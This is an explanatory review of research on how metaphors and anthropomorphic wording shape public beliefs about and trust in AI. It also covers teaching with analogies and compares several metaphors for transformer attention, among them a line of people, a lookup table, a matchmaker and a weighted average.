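The human-likeness score describes people's words better than their beliefs. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" sounds more natural than "it is a teacher". But one participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which is about its knowledge, not about whether it has a mind. The growing number of comparisons to friends and assistants is stronger evidence of a change, since it doesn't depend on either score.

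### Do the metaphors explain who trusts AI?

Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors predicted trust. Together, people's age, gender and race, how often they used AI, and when they answered explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained another 6%. For willingness to use AI in future, the total rose similarly, from 10% to 18%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less than others, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

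These results don't show that a metaphor makes anyone trust AI. Someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it, or good experiences with it could lead to both the trust and the metaphor. Each person answered only once, so the researchers couldn't see which came first, and they say their data can't establish cause and effect. Everyone also wrote a metaphor just before rating their trust, so a person who had just typed "thief" may have given a lower rating than they would have otherwise.

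Groups that use more human-like metaphors for AI don't always trust it more. Older people and non-white people gave more human-like metaphors than others and trusted AI more. Women and non-binary people also gave more human-like metaphors than men, but trusted AI less.

### A machine, a tool or a companion

Researchers can separate cause from effect by choosing which description each person gets. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, based on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Each video was less than five minutes long, and all three had the same narrator and a similar introduction and conclusion.

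In November 2024, 470 American adults who knew little about AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated language models on 40 capacities, such as remembering, having intentions or feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers used a statistical method to sort the capacities into three groups.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
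|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are overall | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings for cognitive and emotional capacities but not for bodily ones. Judging by the published margins of error, the overall difference was roughly d = 0.4, larger than the average effect of political metaphors on beliefs (0.29).

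But the video's narrator also said that talking to a language model is like talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you", and called the models "social and intelligent beings". The video showed the model as a robot, while the other two videos showed it as a box. So the result partly shows that people believed what the narrator told them. Chen and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the five capacities the video had mentioned. The difference remained, so people had also drawn conclusions of their own.

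People who watched the companion video believed that models have more of a mind, but they trusted the output of language models less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

The machine video had no detectable effect on the 40 ratings. This was almost inevitable for the emotional and bodily capacities, because people who hadn't seen the companion video already rated them near the lowest possible score, but the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall.

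One possible reason they didn't is that the machine video also used a human metaphor. Its script describes next-word prediction correctly, but it says attention helps the model "pay attention" to clues. Viewers consider how they would finish "My favorite summer activity is going to the", perhaps by noticing the words "favorite" and "summer", and the narrator says that attention in language models works similarly. The script doesn't mention queries, averages or feed-forward layers. "Paying attention" was also one of the 40 capacities that people rated afterwards. One item can't change an average of 40 by much, but we can't tell from this experiment what effect a more literal explanation would have.

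### From beliefs to behaviour

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Overall, participants rated the cognitive capacities lower than the first group had, at 5.22 compared with 5.58 for the same items. This agrees with the fall in competence that Cheng and her colleagues found in people's metaphors, although the two teams measured different things.

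Participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said diving there was completely banned.

People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. They agreed with 85% of its consistent answers but only 62% of its inconsistent ones. The gap was wider in the machine group, at 87% and 57%. The machine video therefore seems to have made people more sensitive to contradictions without making them more suspicious in general.

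Rejecting answers that contradict themselves may be a useful habit outside the laboratory, but it was less useful with Theta, because half of those answers were correct.

Using Theta also weakened the companion video's effect. Some people rated the capacities before the factual questions, when they had not yet used Theta, and others rated them afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 for people who rated before using Theta and 5.41 for people who rated after. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.042), but there was a similar drop in the tool group. A few minutes with an unreliable system may be enough to undo much of a flattering video's effect.

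### The same articles with and without human terms

Critics of human terms usually object to words like "thinks" and "decides", not only to claims that a chatbot cares. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested such words by themselves. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, into two versions each. In one version of a sentence, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

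The analysis included 815 Americans who had passed a reading test. They answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can prevent harm, and whether AI is good for society.

An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. By convention, a factor below 3 is inconclusive.

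With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers, but one weak result out of 13 could easily be chance.

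Some of the edits removed human terms and also changed who was described as acting. One version said that recommendation systems influence people, while the plainer version said that companies use them to influence what people buy. The evidence favoured no effect on how much responsibility readers gave to the AI or to its developers, though one might expect such edits to shift responsibility towards the developers.

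A fifth group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they took a much more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The second result is less certain, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading and there was no comparison group. These problems don't affect the main experiment, where both versions came with the same questions.

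Reading the alarming articles in a single session changed some opinions but had no clear effect on most others, including whether people might lose control of AI, which one would expect articles about catastrophe to influence. Where even those articles had no clear effect, it isn't surprising that replacing "think" with "mechanisms" had none either. The experiment is therefore most informative about society and safety testing, where the alarming articles changed opinions and the wording made no difference.

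People also described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words, before and after reading. If reading human terms led people to use them, readers of the articles that described AI in human terms should have used more of them. For the articles about language models, there was strong evidence that they did not (Bayes factor of 18).

### Wording and trust

The most common worry about describing AI in human terms is that it makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products. Each product had two short descriptions, one in human-like language and one in plain language. For each pair, participants saw one product described each way and said which they would be more likely to trust.

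Participants chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. With this many choices, the true figure is unlikely to be more than a percentage point or two higher. The result was almost the same when participants were asked which product would give most users better output.

In two studies by Inie and colleagues, a product's function mattered more to participants than the wording of its description. One participant said, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people." In the first study, people preferred the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, which said that the products knew or believed things. In the second, the human-like descriptions said that the same products acted independently. People again leaned towards these descriptions, though the preference was clear only for the assistants. Human terms may suit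 some products better than others.

A German experiment found that describing a chatbot in machine-like terms increased trust, contrary to the usual worry that human-like terms do. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Some versions used human-like wording that emphasised the chatbot's warmth and empathy, others used machine-like wording that emphasised its precision and objectivity, and others used neither. Presenting AI as progress instead of a risk also increased trust. However, precision and objectivity are also merits, so readers of the machine-like versions may have been responding to the praise rather than to the idea of a machine.

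### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What differed | What people saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The whole message | A video of under five minutes | Companion video raised ratings of mental capacities |
| Hou and colleagues | Human or plain wording | Seven or eight pages | Little or no effect on opinions about AI |
| Inie and colleagues | Human or plain wording | Descriptions of under 80 words | No overall effect on trust |
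| Silva Luna and colleagues | Praise for warmth or precision, and progress or risk | One news article | Small increases in trust |

The content of the claims explains the pattern better than the length of a single session, since the five-minute video had a clear effect and the eight pages didn't. The companion video made new claims about language models, while Hou and her colleagues tried to change the words without changing the claims. In the earlier research on political metaphors, metaphorical concepts also had a larger average effect than metaphorical words.

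The outcomes measured also differed. People may change their minds more easily about whether a model has intentions, a question few have considered, than about whether AI is good for society. But this can't be the whole explanation, because there was also no clear evidence that the wording affected answers about whether AI will be as good as human doctors within 20 years, which is a question about facts rather than values.

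Nobody has separated the two explanations. Researchers could do so by asking readers of the edited articles to rate AI's mental capacities, or by asking viewers of the companion video for their views on jobs and safety testing. Until then, the experiments do not rule out that human terms have a small effect on what people believe goes on inside a model.

These experiments provide even less evidence about repeated exposure. All of them measured beliefs soon after one session, whereas people see words like "learn" and "think" in articles about AI for years. The participants had already seen such words, and even the plainer articles in the experiments kept the phrase "deep learning", so no experiment could compare people who were used to human terms with people who weren't.

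A chatbot's behaviour may shape what people believe about it more than descriptions do. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, most of them young, talked with chatbots that behaved differently. On a seven-point scale, the warmest chatbots seemed 1.3 points more human-like than the coldest. The companion video raised human-likeness by only about 0.5 points, although the two studies differed in too many ways for a strict comparison. The chatbot study also suggests, like earlier evidence, that seeming human and seeming trustworthy are different things. Competence had no clear effect on how human a chatbot seemed, but the most competent chatbots scored 2.3 points higher on trust than the least competent.

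### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment seems to have directly compared what people believe after reading that a transformer is like a lookup table, a market, a network of neurons or a thinking mind. Existing studies compare descriptions of AI in human terms with plain ones, or descriptions of it as a companion with descriptions of it as a tool, so they can't show, for example, whether the lookup metaphor leads people to expect exact quotations or the market metaphor leads them to imagine competing agents.

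Inie and colleagues come closest to testing the neuron metaphor. Some of the product descriptions in their two studies used biological terms, such as "neural nets", "neurons" and "synapses". Across both studies, people said they would trust the product with the biological description in 601 of 1,243 choices (48%), which is close enough to half to be chance. So the terms don't seem to make people trust a product more. The results don't show whether the terms make people think the product works like a brain.

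The machine video comes closest to testing the effect of explaining attention, but it also explained next-word prediction and randomness, so its effects can't be attributed to any one of the three. There is also little research on how experts' metaphors differ from the public's, which Making Science Public lists among the gaps in the field.

### Do people come to see themselves as language models?

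Metaphors can also describe the human mind in terms of machines. People have compared the mind to hydraulic machines, clockwork and computers, and language models are an obvious next candidate. In *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026), the psychologist Valerio Capraro defines the term as "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model".

Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. The first is analogy, in the sense of Gentner's theory. People notice that language models and humans produce similar sentences, and infer that they produce them in similar ways. The second is vocabulary, since terms such as "training data", "prompting" and "hallucination" are now familiar enough for people to use them about their own memories and ideas.

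Humanlike sentences are weak evidence of a humanlike mind, because different processes can produce the same output. Claude, for example, adds two numbers in an unusual way.

Capraro thinks the belief could do harm if it did spread. Employers might see staff as producers of text and find them easier to replace. Doctors might listen to what patients say but give too little weight to how they look. Teachers might accept a fluent answer as proof that a pupil has understood. He expects the belief to appeal less to people such as nurses and therapists, whose work constantly reminds them how much of human life happens without words.

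All of this is a hypothesis. Capraro acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and that some of the risks may turn out to be negligible. The experiments on wording are another reason for caution. People can read many human terms about machines without changing their opinions of the machines, so they may also be able to joke about their own "training data" without changing their opinions of themselves.

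Capraro's definition also makes the hypothesis difficult to test. A survey could measure how many people think the mind works like a language model, but it could not show whether they are biased. Capraro accepts some comparisons as legitimate, because people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. He objects to treating these partial similarities as a general account of thinking. To count the people who do that, researchers would first have to agree on how far the similarities go.

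## How can someone choose and check a metaphor for a transformer?

In May 2023, a teacher at Texas A&M University failed several final-year students after pasting their assignments into ChatGPT and asking whether it had written them. ChatGPT answered that it had, but it also claimed to have written passages from *Crime and Punishment*. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the teacher pictured ChatGPT as a being that knows what it has done.

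"Autocomplete" would have helped him more, because people don't expect a phone to remember whether it suggested a particular message. But it is a poor guide to whether a model can prove a theorem, so the choice of metaphor depends on which questions someone needs to answer with it.

Nobody seems to have tested which metaphors work best for transformers, but researchers have studied analogies in science teaching for decades.

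### What teachers have learned about analogies

Glynn, Duit and Thiele devised a method called Teaching with Analogies. CSUN's *Science Teaching Series* lists the method's six steps: introduce the new subject, review the familiar one, identify the relevant features of both, map the similarities, point out the limits and draw conclusions.

Teachers need to spell out the mapping because people often miss it. In *Teaching by Analogy*, Gray and Holyoak (2021) describe an experiment in which students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. About 10% of students found it unaided. Reading a story about a general who sends small groups of soldiers down many roads to one fortress raised this by about 30 percentage points.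 A hint that the story might help added another 30, so many students had read the right analogy but didn't use it until someone pointed it out.

In *Elaborate Analogies in Science Text* (2004), trainee teachers read about three scientific concepts. The text had no analogy, a simple analogy, or an analogy that used words and pictures to make the similarities explicit. The explicit analogies improved their knowledge.

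Pointing out a metaphor's limits may not be enough, however. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, found that medical students held on to mistakes from simple analogies even when teachers and textbooks had warned them. Many had learned about blood flow by picturing household pipes. They knew that blood vessels stretch, unlike pipes, but still explained the effects of stretching as if only the width of the vessel mattered. Technical words misled them too, and "attention" could mislead people about transformers in the same way. "Compliance" means stretchiness in the study of blood flow, but some students imagined vessels surrendering to the blood or obeying orders from the nerves.

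Spiro and colleagues collected these mistakes from open-ended discussions and had no comparison group that had learned the subject without analogies, so they can't show how many of the mistakes the analogies caused. But in *Evaluating the effects of analogy enriched text on the learning of science*, children and college students who read explanations with analogies recalled more and made fewer invalid inferences than those who read explanations without them. The two results are compatible if analogies help beginners but hinder later learning, as Spiro and colleagues believe.

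Spiro and colleagues suggest adding further analogies to correct the first. A rowing crew is a good analogy for the tiny arms that pull inside a muscle fibre, but it suggests that they all pull at once and that nothing limits how far the fibre can stretch. A woven finger trap, which tightens as someone pulls on it, shows that stretching has a limit. Students keep both analogies and learn when to use each one. Spiro and colleagues reported good results from informal use, but had not finished formal tests of their technique for combining the analogies.

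*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) indirectly supports comparing metaphors. Across 57 experiments, people learned more when they compared cases than when they studied them in other ways or had ordinary lessons (d = 0.50). But most of these comparisons were between examples of one idea, such as two solutions to an equation, rather than between metaphors with different faults.

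### Why "that makes sense" is a poor test

An analogy can also make people misjudge what they have understood. In *When Analogies Harm*, Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) gave students texts on subjects such as lightning and the circulatory system, with or without analogies. After each text, the students predicted their score on a short test.

In the second experiment, with 98 students, the analogies raised test scores. But they made predictions worse among the nearly two-thirds of readers who judged their understanding by superficial signs, such as how interesting or familiar a text seemed. When given analogies, these readers tended to do worst on the subjects they thought they had understood best. In a third experiment, students made better predictions when the researchers told them to consider whether they could explain the process to a friend.

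The easiest question to ask about a metaphor is whether it feels clear. The rating scale in *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) includes this question under the name "coherence". Raters must also list the key elements of the new subject and find a counterpart for each in the familiar one. That second check is better, but it works in only one direction. It would show that a metaphor for attention has nothing corresponding to the values, but it could miss something the metaphor adds, such as a person who decides what to attend to. To find additions, someone also has to list the elements of the familiar thing and look for each in the computation.

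### A line of people

One analogy covers nearly the whole transformer, so it suits this two-way check. People stand in a line, each holding a word that nobody else can see, and each has to guess the word held by the person in front. They can shout questions to everyone behind them, but the people in front can't hear. In "The dogs in the yard", the person holding "yard" is at the front and has to guess what word a newcomer would hold. It would be useful for that person to ask whether the subject is singular or plural, which the person holding "dogs" can answer.

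| In the line | In the transformer |
|---|---|
| What one person knows so far | One token's vector in the residual stream |
| A question shouted backwards | A query |
| What determines who answers | The keys |
| The information passed forward | The values |
| Thinking alone between questions | A feed-forward layer |
| The guess about the person in front | The probabilities for the next token |

The analogy correctly shows that everyone works at the same time and that information moves only towards the front. It also makes induction heads easy to follow. The person holding the second "Ada" asks who has an "Ada" directly behind them, and the person holding "Quill" answers, having already learned which word is behind them.

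Checking the line metaphor element by element reveals several features that a transformer lacks. People can stay silent when they have nothing useful to offer, but softmax attention weights always sum to one. People also fit their answers to the question, whereas a token's value in a given head is the same for every token that receives it, and only the attention weight changes. The people in a line have different memories and abilities, while the model applies the same learned weights at every position.

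A small change to the metaphor fixes some of these problems. Each person writes a note before anyone asks a question. A machine then sends each questioner a blend of the notes from the people behind them, giving more weight to notes that fit the question. People no longer choose whether to answer or what to say in reply.

The analogy of people in a line still assumes much of what an explanation of a language model should account for, because people already understand language. It explains how information gets from "dogs" to "yard", but not how any part of the model came to handle plurals. Like describing heads as bidding, it could also lead readers to picture a crowd of small agents inside the model.

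### One sentence explained three ways

Suppose a model is processing "The cat slept because it was tired", and one attention head passes information from "cat" to "it". A real model might need several heads and layers to do this.

An attention head can be described as a lookup. The query from the word "it" is for something the text has mentioned. The key for "cat" matches, and the head returns the value stored under that key.

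Someone who pictures an attention head as a lookup table could be asked what the head returns for "it" in a sentence that begins "Because it was late", where "it" doesn't refer to anything. A table with no matching entry would return nothing, but the head still has to divide its weight between "Because" and "it", so it returns a blend of their values.

An attention head can be described as a matchmaker. "It" has a list of what it is looking for, such as a noun for something that can be tired, and "cat" has a list of what it offers. The head connects the two words because the lists match.

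The word "cat" receives no information from later words such as "it", but the matchmaker metaphor would probably lead a reader to think otherwise, because a matchmaker's introductions are mutual.

**As a weighted average.** The head scores each word that "it" can use, turns the scores into weights and averages the values. In this invented example, the first number in each value represents being an animal and the second represents sleeping:

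| Word | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.036 | (0, 0) |
| cat | 3 | 0.730 | (4, 0) |
| slept | 1 | 0.099 | (0, 2) |
| because | 0 | 0.036 | (0, 0) |
| it | 1 | 0.099 | (0, 0) |

The result is roughly (2.9, 0.2), mostly information about an animal with a little about sleeping. The layer uses this result to update the vector for "it".

"Cat" can still dominate the result even if 1,000 other words come before "it". If "cat" scores 10 and the other words score 0, "cat" gets about 96% of the weight. Someone who thinks of the average mark in a large class would not expect this, because one pupil hardly affects that average.

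| Question | Lookup suggests | Matchmaking suggests | Average suggests | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nothing fits, does "it" receive nothing? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does "cat" receive information from "it"? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can "cat" dominate among 1,000 other words? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

For each question, at least one of the three pictures leads to the right answer, which makes them the kind of set that Spiro and colleagues recommend. But a reader can't go with the majority, because two of the three are wrong about the first question. Someone has to say which picture to use for which question. Readers who can follow the arithmetic have an advantage, because they can answer the first and third questions from the formula for the weights, and the second from the rule that hides later words.

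### Attempts to teach and design with better pictures

Several projects published in 2026 try to give people a more accurate picture of language models. Some of the makers know much more than others about whether their project works.

*LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes workshops in which people build a language model on paper. They read a children's book, use a grid to tally which words follow which, and roll dice to generate sentences. About 400 people have taken part, many of them senior public servants in Australia. Their most common conclusion was that language models are "just" doing probability, without reasoning or understanding.

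The grid is a good model of how software picks a token from a list of probabilities, but not of how a transformer computes those probabilities. A grid of word pairs uses only the latest word, so after "yard" it can't use an earlier "dogs" to choose "are" over "is". An optional lesson adds a handmade version of attention, but the usual workshop leaves it out. Participants can therefore learn something true about how the output is picked and still conclude too much about the computation behind it. Swift reports that people enjoyed the workshops, but did not test their understanding or use a control group.

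*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a Finnish university course in which 162 students trained a tiny transformer in their web browsers. Before and after the training, the students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%, and mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that a web search had failed, fell from 37 to 10.

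There was no control group, so part of this change could come from students answering the same question twice. The tiny model is also an analogy for a large one, and students may have assumed the two were more alike than they are. Many wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. That is a sensible explanation for the model on their laptops, but a large chatbot trained on trillions of tokens can still invent a fact.

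The jigsaw puzzle *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* uses cartoons. An illustrator drew about 50 sketches while experts and non-experts talked for four hours, and 31 became cards with explanations on the back. One card says that ChatGPT is not a database and offers next-word prediction as a replacement for that metaphor. In its cartoon, someone asks ChatGPT where it found an answer, and ChatGPT offers to Google it. Another card replaces one metaphor with another by explaining that a transformer can "look at all the words in a sentence at the same time".

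Visitors first tried the puzzle at a public science event in late 2025. About ten people asked about buying a copy, but the makers collected no structured data. The makers have since begun an evaluation in which people finish the puzzle and then fill in a questionnaire about how well they feel they understand AI. Wiley and colleagues found this kind of judgement unreliable, and the published plan includes no test before the puzzle.

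Designers can also build a metaphor into the product. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that a chat window is a human metaphor, because people take turns with a chatbot as they do when texting a friend. As less human alternatives, it proposes that an interface could look like a fire or a power generator and display the energy it uses, or look like a data centre and show what the system has inferred about the user. The paper also suggests exaggerating the human metaphor, with a chatbot employee that claps loudly after everything the user types, so that its praise feels hollow.

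These proposals are about what surrounds the computation, such as energy, data and labour. Comparing a model to a fire correctly conveys that answers consume resources, but it doesn't help predict whether an answer is true. The generator metaphor is also inaccurate because a model uses electricity rather than producing it. So and colleagues present their ideas as a provocation and have not tested them with users. They suggest future studies could measure whether such interfaces reduce over-reliance on AI.

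### Would it be better to drop metaphors?

Since every metaphor misleads someone, a writer might prefer to describe the computation literally. Experiments on science texts suggest a trade-off. In the four experiments in *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* (Donnelly and McDaniel, 1993), people answered basic questions best after a literal explanation, but questions requiring inference best after an analogy. In the experiment that compared individuals, the pattern was strong among people new to science.

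If this holds for transformers, a literal text would be better for teaching that attention weights sum to one. A metaphor might help more when a reader has to work out what happens in an unfamiliar case, but only if it leads to the right inference, as the questions about "it" and "cat" show.

Metaphors don't necessarily save space either. In Wiley and colleagues' first experiment, analogies added an average of 188 words to texts of about 550 without improving test scores. Scores improved after the researchers dropped the analogy between the atom and the solar system, which seemed to be the only one that hadn't helped, and wove the others into the explanations. "A fuzzy lookup table" is much shorter than an account of queries, keys and softmax, but it loses most of that advantage once a writer explains what each part of the metaphor stands for and where the metaphor fails.

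A literal account of a transformer is hard to shorten because it depends on vectors, dot products and weighted averages, which many readers would have to learn first. A reader who would give up at the first formula learns more from a rough picture.

Writers can reduce the drawbacks of both analogies and literal explanations. McDaniel and Donnelly (1996), in *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation*, found that highlighting key words in a text that used an analogy brought factual learning back up to about the level of a literal text. Asking readers to explain why the facts were true improved both factual learning and inference, with or without an analogy. A literal explanation followed by a question such as "Why can't 'cat' receive anything from 'it'?" may therefore be a good alternative to a metaphor.

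A writer doesn't need a metaphor for every part of an explanation. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), a study of AI-written analogies for school lessons, students found many of the analogies redundant and could recall few of the concepts taught with them. One biology teacher advised using an analogy only for the hardest part of a lesson on hormones, the feedback loop, and having students memorise the other details. For a transformer, the hardest part might be how a query and a key produce a weight. A writer can simply state that a model reads text as tokens.
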